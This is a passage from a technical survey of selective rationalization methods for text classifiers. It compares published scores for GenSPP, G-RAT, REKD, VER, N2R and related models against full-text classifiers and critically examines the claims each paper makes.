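GenSPP, the model that Ruggeri and Signorelli train by genetic search, doesn't use gradients for the generator at all. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines the better ones, adds random changes and repeats. Here each candidate is a complete set of generator parameters:

1. Create 50 generators with random parameters.
2. For each generator, train a new predictor from scratch for three passes through the data, with the generator frozen.
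3. Score each generator by its predictor's loss and by the length and contiguity of its masks.
4. Pair up generators, with better odds for higher scores, and swap their parameters from a random point onwards.
5. Add a little random noise to every parameter of the new generators, then train predictors for them and score them too.
6. Keep the 25 best generators and fill the other 25 places by a draw that favours high scores.
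7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for 100 generations.

Because the generator needs no gradient, it can use a hard threshold, and the score can take any form. Ruggeri and Signorelli use the geometric mean of one minus the prediction loss and one minus the mask penalty. A generator with a loss of 0 and the maximum penalty of 1 scores 0, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.5. The sum of loss and penalty would be the same for both. Generators whose predictor has a loss above a set limit are supposed to get no credit, but the formula as printed would give them the highest score, presumably by mistake.

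In the earlier example with a good and a weak span, gradient descent gets stuck because it compares accuracies of 0.50 and 0.70, both measured with a predictor fitted to the weak span. GenSPP would compare 0.95 with 0.70, since every generator gets its own predictor. This removes interlocking in the strict sense. But a generator that mixes the two spans can still score worse than one that always picks the weak span, so the hump in the loss remains. The search can jump over this hump but is not guaranteed to.

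The token F1 scores below are averages over five seeds, and each is shown next to the best score from the four older models in the same test (FR, MGR, MCD and G-RAT). In the runs with misleading starts, the generator first learned to signal the label through the first word.

| Test | GenSPP | Best older model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial strings | 76.0 ± 0.6% | 65.7 ± 3.8% (MCD) |
| HateXplain | 42.6 ± 0.7% | 36.2 ± 1.6% (G-RAT) |
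| Strings, one of 50 generators misled | 70.5 ± 0.2% | 62.9 ± 2.4% (MCD) |
| HateXplain, one of 50 generators misled | 39.9 ± 0.7% | 34.3 ± 1.2% (G-RAT) |
| Strings, all 50 generators misled | 63.5 ± 0.4% | 62.9 ± 2.4% (MCD) |
| HateXplain, all 50 generators misled | 35.5 ± 0.5% | 34.3 ± 1.2% (G-RAT) |

GenSPP's results are very steady. Its lead on HateXplain is less solid because G-RAT scores higher at a lower target rate. The test with one misled generator is easy for GenSPP because it can discard that generator and continue with the other 49. When all 50 start as noisy copies of the misled one, GenSPP's lead in that test shrinks to about a point.

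On HateXplain, GenSPP selects nothing in posts without hate speech. Ruggeri and Signorelli count this as flexibility that models with a target length lack. But the predictor can then recognise a harmless post by its empty rationale, in which case the generator has already classified the post and the mask only passes on the label. GenSPP was somewhat worse than G-RAT at predicting labels, with a macro F1 of 69.7% against 73.9%. The loss limit used on HateXplain may contribute to this, since at 0.6 it is not far below the 0.69 that a predictor gets by guessing between two equally common classes.

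The artificial strings have a similar weakness. Each contains a three-letter sequence that determines its class, and the researchers designed the task so that a model would need all three letters. GenSPP classified 99% of the strings correctly while selecting only 2.3 letters on average, so the task evidently allows shortcuts.

The method takes much longer to run than the older models. A run on HateXplain took about 78 minutes instead of 2.5 to 4.8, and a run on the strings took 36 minutes instead of 7 to 9. If every generation brings 50 new generators, as the main text describes, one run trains about 5,000 predictors. Ruggeri and Signorelli evaluated them one after another, so parallel hardware would shorten the run but not reduce the total computation.

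These times are also for tiny networks. On HateXplain, the generator and predictor together have about 4,300 trainable parameters, and no post is longer than 30 tokens. BERT Base has about 110 million parameters. Random changes probably would not find a good generator among that many parameters, and Ruggeri and Signorelli leave the question to future work.

### A guide with access to the full text

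G-RAT was the strongest older model on HateXplain. Hu and Yu (2024) proposed it in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* to remedy both poor rationales and masks that encode the label. It adds a guide network that processes the full text, gives every word a weight $a_t$, and predicts the label from the weighted hidden states. The guide trains only on its own prediction error. Training pulls the rationale model towards the guide in two ways.

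The generator learns to imitate the guide's weights. Since these add up to 1 over the text, Hu and Yu first turn them into targets between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{a}_t = \min\left(1,\ \frac{a_t}{\bar{a}}\right),$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average weight. If four words have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.25 and the targets are 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.4. The predictor, meanwhile, learns to match the guide's output. The extra loss is

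$$5\,c\,L_{\text{imitate}} + (1-c)\,L_{\text{match}},$$

where $L_{\text{imitate}}$ is the cross-entropy between the generator's output and the targets, and $L_{\text{match}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions. The coefficient $c$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training. Early on, the guide mainly steers the generator, which should not depend on it for too long. Later it mainly steers the predictor, by which time its own predictions have become reliable.

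Hu and Yu also add random noise to the scores used to compute the guide's weights. They reason that noise makes it harder for the generator to encode the label in the positions of the selected words, and that adding it directly to the mask would destabilise training. They discard the guide after training, so the predictor still has no access to unselected words.

G-RAT's guide has separate weights, whereas in A2R the generator's own weights feed the soft predictor. This difference may matter when training starts badly. In the palate test, the predictor first trained for 20 passes on the wrong sentence. A2R and the basic model both ended with a token F1 of 0.6%, while FR reached 52.9% and G-RAT 59.0%.

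Hu and Yu also misled the generator through the first word, as in the FR paper's test, until its signal reached a given accuracy. These are the token F1 scores after joint training, in percent:

| Accuracy of the signal | Smell: basic | Smell: FR | Smell: G-RAT | Palate: basic | Palate: FR | Palate: G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 61.6 | 69.3 | 74.7 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| 65% | 45.9 | 42.8 | 73.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 59.6 |
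| 70% | 43.1 | 38.5 | 71.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50.4 |
| 75% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 58.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

G-RAT withstands a considerably stronger false signal than the other two models, but it eventually fails too. Its label accuracy stayed above 80% even in the runs where almost none of the words it selected were in the human highlights.

In ordinary training, G-RAT had a higher token F1 than FR on five of six beer and hotel datasets, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. This is weak evidence, because Hu and Yu don't report the spread over seeds and copied FR's scores from earlier papers. For the basic model on palate, they list a copied score of 65.5% and a score of 50.6% from their own reimplementation, a gap several times larger than any of G-RAT's leads over FR. Within their own setup, both parts of the extra loss helped on every dataset. On smell, removing the imitation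 of weights lowered the score by 11.3 points, and removing the matching of predictions lowered it by 7.4.

Ruggeri and Signorelli's retest is more convincing because it was independent and used five seeds. It confirmed G-RAT's lead over FR on HateXplain, but on the artificial strings G-RAT scored only 50.2 ± 7.8%, below both FR and MCD.

### A larger model as teacher

Dai and Goebel take advice from a rationale model that has already finished training. In their method, REKD, a small student copies the selections and predictions of a larger teacher while also training on the task itself. The loss is

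$$0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}} + 0.7\left[\,0.5\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(s_t^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, s_t^{\text{student}}\big) + \tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{y}^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \hat{y}^{\text{student}}\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}}$ is the student's usual prediction loss plus length penalty, $s_t$ is the soft Gumbel-Softmax gate for word $t$, and $\tau$ is the temperature of the gates and of the predictions that the student copies. The temperature falls exponentially from 5 to 0.1, so it is about 0.7 halfway through training.

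The falling temperature gives the student easy targets first. Suppose the teacher keeps "ruby" with probability 0.95 and "and" with probability 0.2. Ignoring the random noise, the student's targets for the two words are 0.64 and 0.43 at the start, 0.98 and 0.12 halfway, and practically 1 and 0 at the end. The student first learns which words the teacher is more likely to keep and only later has to reproduce definite choices.

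The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the weak gradients that result when a high temperature softens the predictions. It falls to only 0.01 by the end of training, so the copying of predictions fades out. The rationale term has no such factor. Dai and Goebel show that if it did, the gradient for the selections would vanish as the temperature fell.

The table shows accuracy over ten seeds. CIFAR-100 has 100 kinds of image, which Dai and Goebel group into 20 classes.

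| Student and dataset | Without teacher | With teacher | Average of teacher-size models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Small, IMDB | 88.1 ± 0.5% | 90.6 ± 0.2% | 91.2% |
| BERT Mini, IMDB | 86.3 ± 0.5% | 89.2 ± 0.2% | 91.2% |
| ViT Small, CIFAR-10 | 88.9 ± 1.9% | 96.8 ± 0.6% | 96.4% |
| ViT Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 79.7 ± 5.4% | 93.6 ± 0.3% | 96.4% |
| ViT Small, CIFAR-100 | 77.9 ± 2.8% | 84.5 ± 1.5% | 83.0% |
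| ViT Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 64.5 ± 0.5% | 77.7 ± 0.7% | 83.0% |

All six students improved, and five also became steadier, although all students on the same dataset had the same teacher. On IMDB, both students beat full-text classifiers of their own size, which scored 88.9% and 87.7%. Those classifiers had no teacher, so this doesn't show that using a tenth of the words works better than using the full text.

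Variants of the training on CIFAR-10 show where the gain comes from:

| Training of the student | ViT Small | ViT Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 88.9% | 79.7% |
| Teacher of the student's own size | 91.1% | 82.0% |
| Copies only the predictions | 70.2% | 65.0% |
| Copies only the selections | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Copies both, no training of its own | 96.7% | 92.8% |
| Full method | 96.8% | 93.6% |

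Copying the teacher's selections accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and students that copied only its predictions did much worse than students with no teacher. The student's own joint training adds at most 0.8 points. REKD therefore works mainly by replacing the search for a rationale with ordinary supervised learning. The search still has to succeed once, in the teacher, which is a larger model and takes extra compute to train.

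Dai and Goebel compare REKD only with the same students without a teacher, not with G-RAT or other methods for stabilising joint training. They also don't measure agreement with human highlights, which they consider a flawed standard. They argue that if biased data lead a model to diagnose cancer from a hospital's name, the name is a good rationale because it lets the user see that the diagnosis shouldn't be trusted. This is a fair point about faithfulness, but it means their results show that the selections are more predictive, not necessarily that they are easier to understand. A student could also inherit a code from its teacher. Dai and Goebel expect copying to discourage such codes, provided someone has checked the teacher first.

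### Training the predictor on nearby selections

In 2025, Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, asked what the generator's feedback actually measures. For a rationale $Z$ and label $Y$, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$H_c(Y, \hat{Y} \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid Z) \,\|\, P(\hat{Y} \mid Z)\big).$$

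The first part is the uncertainty about the label that remains given the rationale, whatever the predictor. The second is how badly the current predictor fits that rationale. The generator should minimise only the first part but receives the sum. With invented numbers, this can reverse the ranking of two rationales:

| Rationale | Remaining uncertainty | Predictor's misfit | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
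| Better one, rarely selected | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Weaker one, usually selected | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The predictor fits rarely selected rationales poorly because it has hardly trained on them. Liu and colleagues found that the generator soon stops exploring. After about 100 passes through the beer appearance data, the masks from two successive training steps differed by only about 4%, or roughly two words in the longest reviews. Training accuracy kept rising, but validation accuracy and agreement with the highlights did not.

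They also tested the trained predictor on human highlights from hotel reviews, and it was sometimes much less accurate on these than on the model's own rationales. They attribute this to misfit, on the plausible but untested assumption that the highlights are more informative.

Liu and colleagues tried training the predictor on random masks so that it wouldn't become fitted to particular selections of words. They did this for 300 passes, then froze the predictor and trained the generator for another 300. The method didn't work at all, because the predictor learned too little from random selections, which consisted mostly of irrelevant words. Annotators had marked only about 18% of the words in these reviews.

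The VER method is a compromise that keeps the cross-entropy but changes the masks on which the predictor trains. During training, it drops each selected word with probability 0.3 and selects a random unselected word in place of each one dropped. If the generator selects ten words, the predictor receives about seven of them and about three others. The rationale's length stays the same, and the method needs no additional network.

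VER relies on the assumption that the best rationale differs from the current one by only a few words. When 15% of a 145-word review is selected, each unselected word has about a 5% chance of entering the mask, so the predictor will rarely train on a complete phrase from another sentence. VER should therefore help more when the rationale is nearly right than when the generator is stuck on the wrong sentence.

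### Replacing the generator's loss

*Breaking Free from MMI* finds a different fault in the cross-entropy loss, which gives little reward for completing a rationale. If a review says "the food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough to predict a positive label. Once the generator has selected one half, adding the other hardly lowers the loss.

To measure this, the researchers took the words that people had highlighted as describing a beer's smell, replaced a share of them with random words from the same review, and passed the result to a trained predictor. Accuracy rose with the share of highlighted words that remained, but more slowly once that share exceeded about 60%. The norm (length) of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the rationale instead rose faster when that share was high.

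Their method, N2R, uses this norm as the generator's objective. If $\mathrm{enc}(Z)$ is the encoder's vector, the two networks minimise

$$\text{generator: } -\log \lVert \mathrm{enc}(Z) \rVert_2, \qquad \text{predictor: cross-entropy}.$$

The justification comes from work on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained layer usually responds strongly to only some directions in its input space. For example, a layer that passes on the first component of a vector and ignores the second turns (3, 0) into an output of length 3 and (0, 3) into an output of length 0. Features that the network has learned to use should therefore produce longer vectors than unfamiliar ones.

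N2R addresses incomplete rationales, but there is no obvious reason why it would prevent interlocking. Familiarity depends on what the predictor has trained on, so a predictor that has specialised in a weak span should respond most strongly to that span.

The VER and N2R papers share most of their authors and report identical scores for the basic model and for A2I, a recent method that attacks the predictor to expose misleading patterns, so their token F1 scores (in percent) can be compared directly. All models select about 15% of the text, and the averages are over five seeds.

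| Dataset | Basic model | A2I | VER | N2R | N2R plus cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 ± 2.1 | 67.1 ± 1.3 | 72.0 ± 1.5 | 72.7 ± 2.1 | 75.2 |
| Beer smell | 65.8 ± 10.4 | 67.6 ± 2.5 | 70.0 ± 3.1 | 68.7 ± 1.1 | 71.3 |
| Beer palate | 51.2 ± 4.0 | 55.8 ± 4.1 | 59.9 ± 4.7 | – | – |
| Hotel location | 52.6 ± 1.9 | 53.1 ± 2.2 | 56.1 ± 0.4 | – | – |
| Hotel service | 46.8 ± 1.4 | 47.1 ± 1.5 | 48.0 ± 0.6 | 48.6 ± 0.6 | 49.5 |
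| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 ± 0.8 | 36.5 ± 0.7 | 38.3 ± 0.7 | 39.8 ± 0.6 | 40.4 |

Both methods beat the basic model everywhere, most clearly on beer appearance and hotel cleanliness. Adding the cross-entropy back to the generator's loss improves N2R further on all four datasets. The researchers' explanation is that cross-entropy gives the stronger signal while the rationale is still poor, and the norm gives the stronger signal when the rationale is nearly complete.

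The papers' summaries present their gains somewhat favorably. VER's headline gain of 6.6 points, on beer palate, is its lead over NIR, an older method that replaces uninformative words in the rationale with random ones. VER leads A2I, the best competitor there, by 4.1 points. N2R's stated relative gain of 5.1% on hotel service uses the score of the combined version, and N2R alone gains 3.2%.

The score of an older model such as NIR also depends heavily on how researchers set it up. On beer smell, NIR scored 65.1% in the N2R paper and 68.8% in the VER paper, where the researchers searched for its best noise level. N2R's 68.7% is no improvement on the higher score. Neither paper compares its method with FR, MGR or G-RAT in these experiments.

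With BERT as the encoder and a selection rate of about 10%, VER scored 47.2 ± 7.9% on beer appearance and N2R scored 49.9 ± 2.5%. The best competitor scored 39.0%, but the researchers copied that figure from an earlier paper. VER's large spread suggests that it doesn't make BERT-based training steady. On MultiRC and FEVER, VER led NIR by less than one point, well within the spread of the runs.

### One network in three roles

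Some older methods add networks instead. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) proposed a three-player game in which a second predictor is trained to classify the text from the unselected words. The generator's loss rises when this second predictor succeeds, which pushes the generator to include all the evidence in the rationale.

Brinner and Zarrieß build on this game but use a single transformer for all three roles. Their paper first appeared in 2024, and the 2025 version describes the same method. For each text, the network outputs class probabilities and a separate soft mask for every class. It trains in two steps:

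1. It learns to classify the complete, unaltered text, like any ordinary classifier.
2. For the correct class, it creates two altered texts, one that keeps what the mask selects and one that removes it. Both go through the same network again, and the mask learns to make the correct class probable in the first text and improbable in the second.

Only the mask adapts in the second step, so the classifier doesn't learn to classify the altered texts better. It therefore never specialises in a particular selection, which rules out interlocking.

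Each mask value also depends on the neighbouring words. For every word $i$ the network outputs a strength $w_i$ and a width $v_i$, and the mask value at word $j$ is

$$m_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-(i-j)^2/v_i}\Big).$$

A penalty keeps the widths close to 3. At that width, a word passes on 72% of its strength to each immediate neighbour, 26% to each word two places away and 5% to each word three places away. This produces unbroken phrases without a contiguity penalty. Brinner and Zarrieß found such a penalty ineffective because raising it soon led to degenerate selections.

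The experiments used film reviews and 954 abstracts from invasion biology. Each abstract is labelled with one or more of ten hypotheses that it addresses. For token F1, the number of top-scoring words selected matched the number that annotators had marked. Span F1 measures the overlap between whole passages.

| Model | Reviews, token F1 | Reviews, span F1 | Abstracts, token F1 | Abstracts, span F1 |
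|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Basic model, two networks | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Three-player game | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| A2R | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Trained on human highlights | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The clearest gain is in unbroken passages, which the mask formula was designed to produce. The large lead in token F1 on the abstracts is partly due to using a separate mask for each hypothesis. An abstract can address several hypotheses, and the three competitors in the table use one mask for all of them. On film reviews, where each text has one label, the lead over the basic model is just 0.02.

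The method loses the exclusion guarantee in exchange for this stability. The prediction comes from the full text, so a word outside the mask may still have influenced it, as in YOFO. The method also evaluates its masks by passing altered texts to a classifier that has never trained on such texts. Masks optimised this way can pick up odd patterns that happen to change the output. Brinner and Zarrieß think training one network on many texts reduces this problem compared with optimising a mask for each text separately, since the odd patterns differ from text to text. Training takes longer because it needs extra passes through the network and the masks converge more slowly than the classifier.

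The method's macro F1 for classification was 0.975 on film reviews, compared with 0.965 for a standard classifier, and 0.710 on the abstracts, compared with 0.748. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute such differences partly to variation between training runs, but they report no repeated runs with different seeds, so the lead of 0.02 on film reviews could easily be due to chance. They also used human highlights on the validation data to choose which version of each model to test, so the method still relies on some human annotation.

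## Accuracy compared with classifiers that read the whole text

Lei and colleagues compared rationales with full beer reviews by training their model to predict the ratings for all aspects at once and plotting its squared error against the share of text it kept. Their best full-text network had an error of 0.0087, and the rationale models came close with only a small part of each review. Even with the full text, a linear SVM had a higher error, at 0.0154 when trained on the same 260,000 reviews and 0.0100 when trained on all 1.58 million.

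When Bastings and colleagues repeated the plot of error against selection rate, HardKuma had a lower error than REINFORCE when both selected little text. The gap narrowed as they selected more, and the full-text network still had the lowest error.

Later results for the appearance rating alone are mixed. SPECTRA had a lower error than a classifier that read the full text (0.017 against 0.019), while the bottleneck model of Paranjape and colleagues had a higher one (0.016 against 0.015). Neither difference means much, since a HardKuma run by Guerreiro and Martins that apparently selected almost no words still had an error of at most 0.020.

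### Classification scores side by side

Most other comparisons are on classification tasks. Each row below compares a rationale model with a full-text classifier from the same study. Both scores are in percent and use the same measure, either accuracy or F1, depending on the study. A dash means the score was listed without a selection rate.

The BigBird rows come from *UNIREX* (2021), which proposes training a classifier and a rationale extractor together and compares this method with A2R. The A2R scores in those rows are averages over five selection rates between 1% and 50%. BigBird is a pretrained transformer that reads up to 4,096 tokens, eight times as many as BERT. "Bottleneck" is the model with the KL penalty, and "basic" is a 2025 rebuild of the two-network design.

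| Task | Model | Encoder | Text kept | Full text | Rationale | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five classes | HardKuma | Recurrent | About 40% of words | 47.4 | 45.8 | −1.6 | Bastings and colleagues |
| SST | HardKuma | Recurrent | – | 86.2 | 84.1 | −2.1 | *The Explanation Game* |
| SST | SPECTRA | Recurrent | 20% of words | 83 | 80 | −3 | Guerreiro and Martins |
| SST | A2R | BigBird | 1–50% of words | 93.8 | 79.4 | −14.4 | *UNIREX* |
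| IMDB | HardKuma | Recurrent | – | 91.8 | 91.1 | −0.7 | *The Explanation Game* |
| IMDB | SPECTRA | Recurrent | 20% of words | 90 | 90 | 0 | Guerreiro and Martins |
| AgNews, two topics | HardKuma | Recurrent | – | 96.3 | 96.4 | +0.1 | *The Explanation Game* |
| AgNews, four topics | SPECTRA | Recurrent | 20% of words | 93 | 92 | −1 | Guerreiro and Martins |
| Yelp, five classes | HardKuma | Recurrent | – | 75.8 | 74.4 | −1.4 | *The Explanation Game* |
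| Hotels | SPECTRA | Recurrent | 15% of words | 87 | 91 | +4 | Guerreiro and Martins |
| Movies | Bottleneck | BERT | 40% of sentences | 91.0 | 84.0 | −7.0 | Paranjape and colleagues |
| Movies | A2R | BigBird | 1–50% of words | 95.3 | 79.8 | −15.5 | *UNIREX* |
| Movies | Basic | Transformer | – | 96.5 | 93.0 | −3.5 | Brinner and Zarrieß |
| FEVER | Bottleneck | BERT | 10% or 20% of sentences | 89.5 | 84.7 | −4.8 | Paranjape and colleagues |
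| MultiRC | Bottleneck | BERT | 25% of sentences | 66.8 | 62.1 | −4.7 | Paranjape and colleagues |
| MultiRC | A2R | BigBird | 1–50% of words | 69.8 | 36.4 | −33.4 | *UNIREX* |
| BoolQ | Bottleneck | BERT | 20% of sentences | 65.6 | 65.2 | −0.4 | Paranjape and colleagues |
| Evidence Inference | Bottleneck | BERT | 20% of sentences | 52.1 | 46.3 | −5.8 | Paranjape and colleagues |
| E-SNLI | A2R | BigBird | 1–50% of words | 90.8 | 52.7 | −38.1 | *UNIREX* |
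| Biology abstracts | Basic | Transformer | – | 77.6 | 75.3 | −2.3 | Brinner and Zarrieß |

FEVER has two selection rates because versions of the paper differ on the target.

Some of the claims that accompany these scores are slightly overstated. Bastings and colleagues write that HardKuma matches the full text on five-class SST when it keeps about 40% of the words, which is true on the validation set but not on the test set, where it is 1.6 points behind. That gap is twice the spread they report for the full-text classifier, though HardKuma is still well ahead of the REINFORCE version at 42.2%. Paranjape and colleagues write that their model is within 10% of the full-text score on every task, but on Evidence Inference the relative loss is 11%.

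### The choice of full-text classifier

SPECTRA's gap on SST looks small partly because it is measured against a weak LSTM. BigBird reading the whole text scores about 11 points higher than that LSTM on the same dataset, but A2R with BigBird does no better than SPECTRA with an LSTM. The encoder isn't the only possible reason for A2R's larger gap, since the two methods and their selection rates also differ. But Jain and colleagues' REINFORCE model, which used BERT, also trailed the full-text classifier on SST, by 16 points.

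A simple classifier that reads the whole text can be more accurate than a neural one that reads only a rationale. *The Explanation Game* includes a linear bag-of-words model, which counts the words of a text and ignores their order. It correctly classified 82.5% of SST sentences and 89.0% of IMDB reviews, compared with 82.0% and 87.0% for a rationale model trained with REINFORCE. A linear model also shows the exact weight of each word, so it is worth trying before training two networks if the goal is a transparent sentiment classifier. HardKuma beat the bag-of-words model on all four classification datasets, with the largest gap on Yelp (74.4% against 68.8%).

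The table omits the same study's SNLI results because the rationale models used a stronger architecture for sentence pairs than the full-text classifier did. Those results would appear to favour rationales, with 85.5% for HardKuma and 78.3% for the full text.

In some rows, the classifier labeled "full-text" read only part of the text. The BERT models of Paranjape and colleagues take at most 512 tokens, and the average Movies review has 774 words. BoolQ articles average about 3,300 tokens and Evidence Inference articles 4,600, so for these two datasets the researchers picked one excerpt per article by its word overlap with the question. The 0.4-point gap on BoolQ is therefore between a model that predicts from a rationale and one that reads an excerpt. If the excerpt often lacks the answer, neither model can do well, and using only a rationale can't lower accuracy much.

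Hotels is the only dataset in the table where the rationale model is clearly ahead. SPECTRA beats the full-text classifier there by 4 points, HardKuma by 3 and sparsemax by 2. SPECTRA's lead amounts to about eight of the 200 test reviews, so some of it could be luck. But a real gain is plausible, because annotators marked only about 10% of a hotel review as relevant to its location, and with 12,000 training reviews a classifier can easily pick up misleading patterns from the rest. Lei and colleagues found something similar in question retrieval, where most of the rationales worked better than the full question bodies.

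Paranjape and colleagues suggest that the length penalty acts as this kind of safeguard against misleading patterns, because the bottleneck model beat a version without a penalty on all six tasks, by 5.8 points on Movies and 1.9 on FEVER. A simpler explanation is that they cut every model's rationales to the same share of the text at test time, so the version without a penalty probably had to predict from much less text than it had in training.

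### How many words a task needs

Guerreiro and Martins trained SPECTRA with five word budgets. Each score below comes from a single run, and the last row repeats the full-text averages. Beer scores are squared errors, so lower is better. The other scores are macro F1.

| Budget | SST | AgNews | IMDB | Hotels | Beer appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.578 | 0.870 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.020 |
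| 5% | 0.726 | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 0.799 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.016 |
| 15% | 0.798 | 0.916 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.016 |
| 20% | 0.803 | 0.918 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.017 |
| Full text | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.019 |

The word budget has little effect on accuracy on IMDB. The model is as accurate with two percent of an average review, or five or six words, as it is with 56 words. Film reviews repeat their verdict many times, so a selector needs to find only one or two instances.

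Two percent of an average SST sentence is about a third of a word, so the result at that budget depends on how the program rounds. If it always kept at least one word, most sentences would have a one-word budget at both 2% and 5%, and the two scores should be close. Instead, the score rises from 0.578 at 2% to 0.726 at 5%, which suggests that many sentences had no words at 2%. Doubling the budget from 10%, or roughly two words, to 20% adds almost nothing, although the model still scores about 3 points below a classifier that reads the full text.

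The most striking result is on AgNews, where the model reaches 0.870 with four topics when the generator can select only 2% of the words, about one per news item. But the generator reads the whole item and may pick a word that stands for the topic, so a small gap from the full-text classifier can also mean that the generator does most of the classifying.

The unit of selection also seems to matter. Paranjape and colleagues tried their penalty on a different model, which uses BERT and an LSTM to select words instead of sentences. It scored 93.5 on Movies and 65.6 on MultiRC, compared with 84.0 and 62.1 for the sentence version. A model that selects single words can collect the decisive adjectives from all over a review without including the plot summary in the same sentences. But the architecture changed too, and there is no full-text score for the new one, so the 93.5 doesn't show that selected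 words work better than the full review.

### Missing words or poor selection

A rationale model can lose accuracy because the words it needs are gone or because it kept the wrong ones. To separate the two, Paranjape and colleagues trained a predictor that received exactly the passages that annotators had marked, both in training and at test time. They also trained the bottleneck model with human highlights for a quarter of the training texts. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size:

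| Dataset | Full text | Bottleneck, no highlights | Bottleneck, 25% of highlights | Human highlights as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| Movies | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 71.7 |

Classifiers score higher on every dataset when they read only the human highlights than when they read the full text, by almost 10 points on MultiRC. The highlight scores for BoolQ and Evidence Inference may be swapped, since the development-set scores are 71.7 for BoolQ and 85.4 for Evidence Inference, but the highlights score higher in either order. A classifier can therefore be accurate with most of the text hidden, as long as the right part remains.

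However, these scores overstate what a generator could achieve. *UNIREX* points out that annotators generally mark the evidence for the correct label. In a mixed but positive film review, they would mark the praise and leave out the complaints, so the highlights reveal the label, whereas a generator has to select text without access to it. On the development set for Movies, the predictor with human highlights made no mistakes. For the two datasets with long articles, the highlights may also include evidence that was missing from the excerpts.

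The experiment with a quarter of the highlights is more realistic, because the generator still has to find the evidence in new texts by itself. Training with these highlights reduced the gap from 4.8 points to 0.7 on FEVER and from 4.7 to 0.4 on MultiRC. The model kept the same share of sentences at test time as before, so the improvement can't come from more text. Poor selection therefore caused most of the loss on these two datasets. Adding highlights for more than a quarter of the texts brought little extra gain.

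On Movies the gap shrank only from 7.0 points to 5.6. One likely reason is that the dataset is small. A quarter of the training set is 400 reviews for Movies, but about 6,000 examples for MultiRC and 24,500 for FEVER. On BoolQ the highlights made the predictions slightly worse, which doesn't fit well with the researchers' statement that the model matches the full-text classifier there.

Scores on Evidence Inference barely improved, probably because nearly half of the excerpts lack the marked evidence. DeYoung and colleagues had reported 70.8 on this dataset, 19 points above the "full-text" score in the table, for a pipeline that trains the selector and the predictor separately with human highlights. The pipeline used SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, so the better encoder may account for some of the difference.

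Joint training can lower scores even when the model hides almost none of the text. On the FEVER development set, Paranjape and colleagues' variants that kept 96% and 98% of the text scored 88.5 and 89.0, compared with 90.5 for the full-text classifier. The variant that kept 14% scored 85.6.

*UNIREX* compares joint and separate training at the same selection rates. The separate method is a variant of Jain and colleagues' approach, in which an ordinary classifier reads the full text, a gradient-based method scores the words, and a new predictor trains on the highest-scoring ones. Compared with using the full text, this method lost 1.3 points on Movies and 5.3 on MultiRC, while A2R, the joint method, lost 15.5 and 33.4. Both methods kept the same number of words, so A2R's additional losses must come from how it selected them or how its predictor learned to use them.

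A2R appears to have failed completely to train on MultiRC. Its macro F1 was 36.39 with every seed, which is the score a classifier gets if it always gives the same answer and is right 57% of the time. On SST, the two methods scored about the same, 79.4 for A2R and 78.8 for separate training. The main problem there is probably the missing words, because keeping 1% or 5% of the text leaves less than one word of an average sentence.

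Training A2R on human highlights did not reliably raise its label score in these tests. On Movies, its token F1 rose from 20% to 89%, but its label score fell from 79.8 to 73.2. On E-SNLI, its label score rose from 52.7 to 77.3, still 13 points below the classifier that reads the full text. Even when the generator selects the same text as people do, the predictor must still learn to classify from it.

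### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons with full-text classifiers mostly show smaller gaps. In Brinner and Zarrieß's 2025 results, the basic model trailed a standard classifier by 3.5 points on film reviews and 2.3 on biology abstracts. A2R and the three-player game, which each add a network, both trailed by 1.0 point on the reviews, but A2R trailed by 12.2 on the abstracts and the three-player game by 7.3. Using one mask for all of an abstract's hypotheses may partly explain these larger gaps.

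A2R's gap on Movies was 1.0 point in one study and 15.5 in another. The full-text scores in the two studies are only about a point apart, so they can't explain the difference. The *UNIREX* averages include results at very low selection rates, which may explain some of it. The rest must come from how each group built and trained the model, so a single published gap is weak evidence about a method.

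Dai and Goebel's 2026 results have some of the smallest accuracy gaps for pretrained encoders. On IMDB, the gaps are 0.8 and 1.4 points for the two smaller BERT models without a teacher. A recurrent model could already match full-text accuracy on IMDB in 2021, so this is progress with a new kind of encoder on an easy task.

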